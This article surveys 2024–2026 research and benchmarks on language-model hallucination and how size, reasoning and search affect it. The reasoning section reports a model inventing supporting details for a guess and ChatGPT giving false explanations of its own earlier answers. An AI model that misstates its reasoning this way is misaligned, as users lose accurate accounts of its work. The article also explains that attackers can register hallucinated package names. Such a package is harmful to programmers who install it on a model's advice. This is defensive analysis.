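Large models can differ widely in how often they hallucinate. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, listed hallucination rates from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in June 2026. The rate was 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. This shows that a very large model can still guess almost every time it doesn't know the answer. It doesn't show that size made DeepSeek's model worse, because two companies trained these models in different ways.

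Earlier research had suggested that models guess more as they grow. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Nature, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams, geography and science questions. The larger models, and those with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers. But they also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an earlier model had given none. Avoiding a question isn't always a sign of good judgement, though, as the small models' empty answers on TruthfulQA showed. Size and instruction training also often changed together in these families, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

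Kalai and colleagues argue that smaller models can avoid hallucinations too. To decline a question, a model needs only a fair estimate of whether it knows the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku's results support their argument, though one model is limited evidence.

### Scores in late 2026

The pattern of 2024 did not last. By about March 2026, the best index on Artificial Analysis's original test had risen to 33, from 4.8 four months earlier. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview held the top score. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and drops the old ones that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the old version, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and any rise from the old version to the new one should understate the real improvement.

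Around 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* had a different leader for each measure:

| Measure | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 54 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Accuracy | 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Hallucination rate | 4% | Gemini 4 Argon |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its index of 46 implies a hallucination rate of roughly 69%, with wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. It therefore guessed on most of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index and had a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, those two scores imply that it got about 59% of questions right and only 5% wrong, so Claude Fable 5.1 gave over four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon wasn't among the top three on the index, so its accuracy can't have been much above 48%. Its hallucination rate was so low partly because it left at least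 half of the questions without a fully correct answer.

There is little sign that models improved by learning the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

The scores don't show why hallucination rates fell so far. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4, Google may have changed the size, the training text, the post-training and the amount of reasoning before an answer, and any of these could have contributed. Artificial Analysis compares scores with size only for models that anyone can download, which leaves out the Gemini and Claude models at the top. The experiment with the consistency check shows that a large fall is possible without adding parameters, but it isn't evidence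 that Google used a similar method.

Developers do have a stronger incentive than before. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its main ranking of models now gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%, made up of 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Take a model that knows 40% of the answers and would be right 20% of the time if it guessed at the rest:

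| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It declines the rest | 40% | 0% | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| It guesses at the rest | 52% | 100% | 5.2 + 0 = 5.2 |

The second row would rank first under plain accuracy. The penalty is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because it is part of a ranking that developers already care about, but the instructions still don't state how large it is. It is also a small part of the total score. Another test in the same ranking, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10% and still rewards only correct answers.

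### Requests that nobody could fulfil

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a guess can always turn out to be right. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) ruled out lucky guesses by writing 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy as written. They gave these to 17 downloadable models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others involved something plausible that doesn't exist, such as "dotenv-vault-lite", a supposed JavaScript package. The right response is to point out the problem, and perhaps to offer a real alternative.

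The models wrote code with no basis in reality for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. Most of the remaining replies were sensible, such as correcting a misspelled package name. Dasu and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination even if the model warned that a package might not exist and then used it anyway.

| Parameters | Models | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
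|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and over | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. Size seems to help a good deal with theoretical impossibilities and much less with invented names. This is probably because textbooks and web pages often explain famous impossibility results, but almost nobody writes that a particular package doesn't exist. A model's training data contains little or nothing about either an invented package or a real but obscure one, so the model has trouble telling them apart, but it could still say that it doesn't recognise the name.

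The table mixes size with age, however. All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024, and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so some of the improvement may come from newer training methods. Pairs from the same family are a better guide, but they disagree:

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B and 120B | 46% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B and 32B | 69% | 37% |

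The two gpt-oss models share a training recipe and have the same overall hallucination rate. The larger one did slightly better on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) and no better on nonexistent things (80% against 79%). In the Qwen pair, where the increase in size was similar, the larger model hallucinated about half as often as the smaller one. The largest model in the study, DeepSeek-V3.2 with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on 53% of the requests and accepted all the invented JavaScript and Rust packages.

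One large model, MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, did much better, hallucinating on 23% of all requests and 31% of those about nonexistent things. But on 28 of 361 prompts it used its entire token allowance on reasoning and never replied.

These models could apparently have refused more often without turning down many valid requests. Dasu and colleagues also gave them 91 very similar requests that could be met, and only one of the 1,547 replies was a wrongful refusal. The models reacted mainly to how suspicious a request looked. They accepted a misspelled name 14% of the time, but a correctly spelled fictional JavaScript package 94% of the time. Wording also mattered. Requests presented as examples for a company's internal documents produced false code 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language.

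Invented package names are dangerous because an attacker can register one and fill it with harmful code, which a programmer will install on the model's advice. Two thirds of the hallucinations came with no warning. Dasu and colleagues recommend checking every name against the official registries, a check that works for a model of any size. This check would miss some hallucinations, because in 18% of those about nonexistent things the model used only real packages and gave ordinary code the fictional name.

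## What longer reasoning and search change

GPT-2 generated answers immediately, from memory. Many current models can write pages of reasoning before they answer, and many can search the web. Neither ability adds parameters, so comparing the same model with and without them shows how much accuracy can improve without a larger model.

### Why reasoning recovers some facts and not others

Reasoning lets a model write down intermediate results and build on them. For example, a test called FRAMES includes the question "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" Few web pages connect the painter with the band, but a model that has stored the two facts separately can first write that Picasso died in 1973, and then name *The Dark Side of the Moon* as the band's album from that year. Reasoning also lets a model check details against each other. If it works out Captain Dall's age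 before replying, it can detect that he was too young to join the army.

Reasoning can't recover a stranger's birthday that the training text never gave. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turned this into a theorem. However long the reasoning, it comes from the same fixed parameters, so it can't contain more information about the answer than they do. If a question has m equally likely answers and the parameters hold I bits of information about the right one, then, counting "I don't know" as an error,

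error rate ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

If the model has no information about a birthday, the lower bound on its error rate is 1 − 1/8.51, or 88%. If it has learned only that the birthday is in autumn, it has 2 bits of information and the bound falls to 65%. The bound is loose, since the real error rates are 99.7% and 98.9%. But it doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning, so thinking longer can't lower it.

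The theorem covers facts that nothing else predicts. Most questions are less extreme, and only tests can show how much reasoning helps with them.

### Fourteen models with more time to reason

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without search. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. They lengthened the reasoning by raising the developer's setting for it or, with some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, and counted right and wrong answers as shares of all questions.

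For most models, longer reasoning hardly changed accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no effect on any of the three tests. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but did not improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA, mainly because the smallest reasoning allowance had cut it off halfway.

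Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. The models had become more willing to answer, but hadn't lost any knowledge. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, but it declined to answer 93% of the questions it no longer got wrong and answered only 7% correctly.

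The reasoning suggests how a guess can turn into an answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005", and gave a wrong answer to a question it had declined at low effort. ChatGPT similarly gave false explanations for its early guesses about prime numbers.

### Turning reasoning on

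All these comparisons start from models that already reason a little. Turning reasoning on in the first place makes a bigger difference. These are Zhao and colleagues' results on SimpleQA, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Right, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | On | 41.4% | 14.9% | 74% |
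| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 15.0% | 82.4% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | On | 22.1% | 40.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 10% |

GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers, and fewer wrong ones, when it reasoned first, using about 480 tokens on average. The share of questions it answered rose by only 12 percentage points, while the share it got right rose by 21, so greater willingness to answer can't fully explain the improvement. Its parameters evidently held many facts that it couldn't reliably produce without reasoning first.

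The main change in Gemini 2.5 Flash was that it answered more often, and its answers were about as reliable as before. Qwen3-8B seems to have stored very few of these facts. Reasoning made it decline more questions, which removed most of its errors without raising its accuracy.

The gain was larger on FRAMES, which requires a model to combine facts. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Some of that gain came from attempting more questions, since with minimal reasoning GPT-5 had declined to answer 75% of them.

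Newer results are somewhat more favorable to long reasoning. *HalluHard*, published in February 2026, reports that 46.4% of GPT-5.2's claims about legal cases lacked support when it didn't reason, compared with 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% whatever the setting. GPT-5.2 also declined more questions about obscure facts when it reasoned, whereas GPT-5 mini declined fewer when it reasoned longer. The two studies don't really conflict, because the legal answers were much longer than the ones on SimpleQA and a model can partly work out a legal rule from other rules.

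### The steps of a search and their errors

Search can supply a fact that the model's parameters don't hold. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of facts that are hard to find. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

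None of this is new in principle, since systems that looked up documents already scored 30% to 50% on the questions of which GPT-2 got 4.1% right. But a search has several steps, and each can introduce an error:

1. The model writes a query. If the user's question contains a false assumption, the query may repeat it and find pages that share it.
2. A search engine returns pages. The best page may be missing, and those it does return may be out of date or deliberately false.
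3. The model reads the pages. It may see only a short extract, or fail to open a document.
4. It writes an answer. It may fill gaps from memory or confuse details, as GPT-2 did when it summarised articles.
5. It cites its sources. It may attach a claim to a page that doesn't support it.

Suppose an answer takes five steps, and each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The answer is then right 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. That would be much better than memory for an obscure fact that the model recalls correctly 20% of the time, but worse for a famous one that it recalls correctly 98% of the time.

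### HalluHard: the same models with and without search

*HalluHard* tests the later steps unusually closely. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, each based on the previous reply, so each conversation has three turns. The model being tested is instructed to give a citation for every factual claim.

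An automatic judge then picks up to five claims from each reply, finds the cited source for each and reads its full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as described and supports the claim. One claim in the paper cites the real article that introduced SimpleQA, but describes the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The claim fails because, under the article's criteria, answers must not change over time.

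The hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that fail either test. For programming, it is the share of whole replies that contain an invented package, function or argument. The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of contents. (The annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%.)

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
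|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

(GPT-5.2 had reasoning turned on in both columns.)

Search helped most where the models did worst without it. In two cases where they had done fairly well, GPT-5.2 on law and Claude on programming, search made the results slightly worse. A true claim counts as a failure if the model cites the wrong source for it, and citing from memory is hard, so the rates without search don't mean that most of what these models write is false.

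Search eliminated most bad references. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and Claude's fell from 38.6% to 7.0%. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude's. Part of the difference between the models may come from their choice of sources. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of which were PDFs that the models couldn't open. Claude cited more encyclopedias, and may have made claims that were easier to support.

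### False claims in circulation

HalluHard's questions draw on settled sources such as guidelines and published papers. News is harder because a false story can spread before anyone corrects it, and a search may find the false story first.

*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, a report by the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news stories in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after they had gained web search. The share of all replies that repeated the falsehood rose from about 18% to 35%. Among only the questions the chatbots answered, it rose from roughly 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. So about half of the overall increase came from answering more questions and half from less reliable answers. The models also changed over that year, so search may not be responsible for all of the increase.

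The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published similar tests in August. Over five months, it asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about fake images and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and ChatGPT misidentified an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission. ChatGPT and three Gemini models misidentified a video of a September 2025 march as footage of a march in May 2026.

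Full Fact asked the models again after publishing its corrections. Both Gemini 2.5 models still called the Artemis picture real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still described genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

Some of the later answers cited Full Fact, so at least some of the models could evidently search. But Full Fact used them through programming interfaces (APIs), where the user often has to turn search on, so some of the errors may have come from models working without it. Many of the errors also concern pictures and videos, which a model has to recognise before a text search can help. The 39 errors don't give an error rate for ordinary questions, because they include only failures, on claims chosen because they were misleading people.

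Full Fact's own benchmark had milder results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures as current, and rules for one part of the UK as applying to all of it.

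NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) was also fairly positive. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The results of such tests evidently depend a lot on which false claims the testers choose.

### Whether larger models search better

A larger model may write better search queries, recognise bad sources and read more carefully. If so, scale still improves accuracy, partly by making search more effective. The gains from search therefore do not by themselves show that size matters less than access to documents.

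OpenAI's measurements for biographies on FActScore prompts test this to some extent. They show the percentage of claims that were wrong with browsing off and with browsing on:

| Model | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |

All five models reason before answering. Browsing removed 73% of the errors for both GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in that family. Nano with browsing was more accurate than GPT-5 without it. o4-mini made far more errors than o3 from memory, but slightly fewer when both could browse. This is good evidence that search can replace stored facts, at least when the search is easy. The people in FActScore have Wikipedia pages, so one query will usually find most of the facts needed for a biography.

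Harder searches leave a larger gap between large and small models. In the FACTS tests, GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by 40 points from memory and by 10 with search. Both models searched with Brave, according to Hacks/Hackers, so the remaining gap probably reflects how well each used it. However, the two tests have different questions. GPT-5 mini also declined most of the questions it had to answer from memory, so the 40-point gap overstates the difference in what the two models had stored.

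*HalluHard* tested search only with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't show how much search would help the other models. Without search, the hallucination rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5 nano to 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 60.0% for Opus. Search lowered the rate for Opus by a further 30 points, more than the 19.5-point difference between Haiku and Opus. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, and Haiku and Opus may differ in more than size.

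The quality of the documents a model is given may matter more than longer reasoning or search. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models labelled claims as true, false or something in between. From memory, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that gives every label equal weight. Reasoning added about 0.06, and built-in web search wasn't enough to make them reliable. The largest improvement came when the researchers gave the models evidence that people had already selected, so the models didn't have to find sources or judge which to trust. A larger model may be better at finding and judging sources, but the tests suggest that even strong models have trouble with this.
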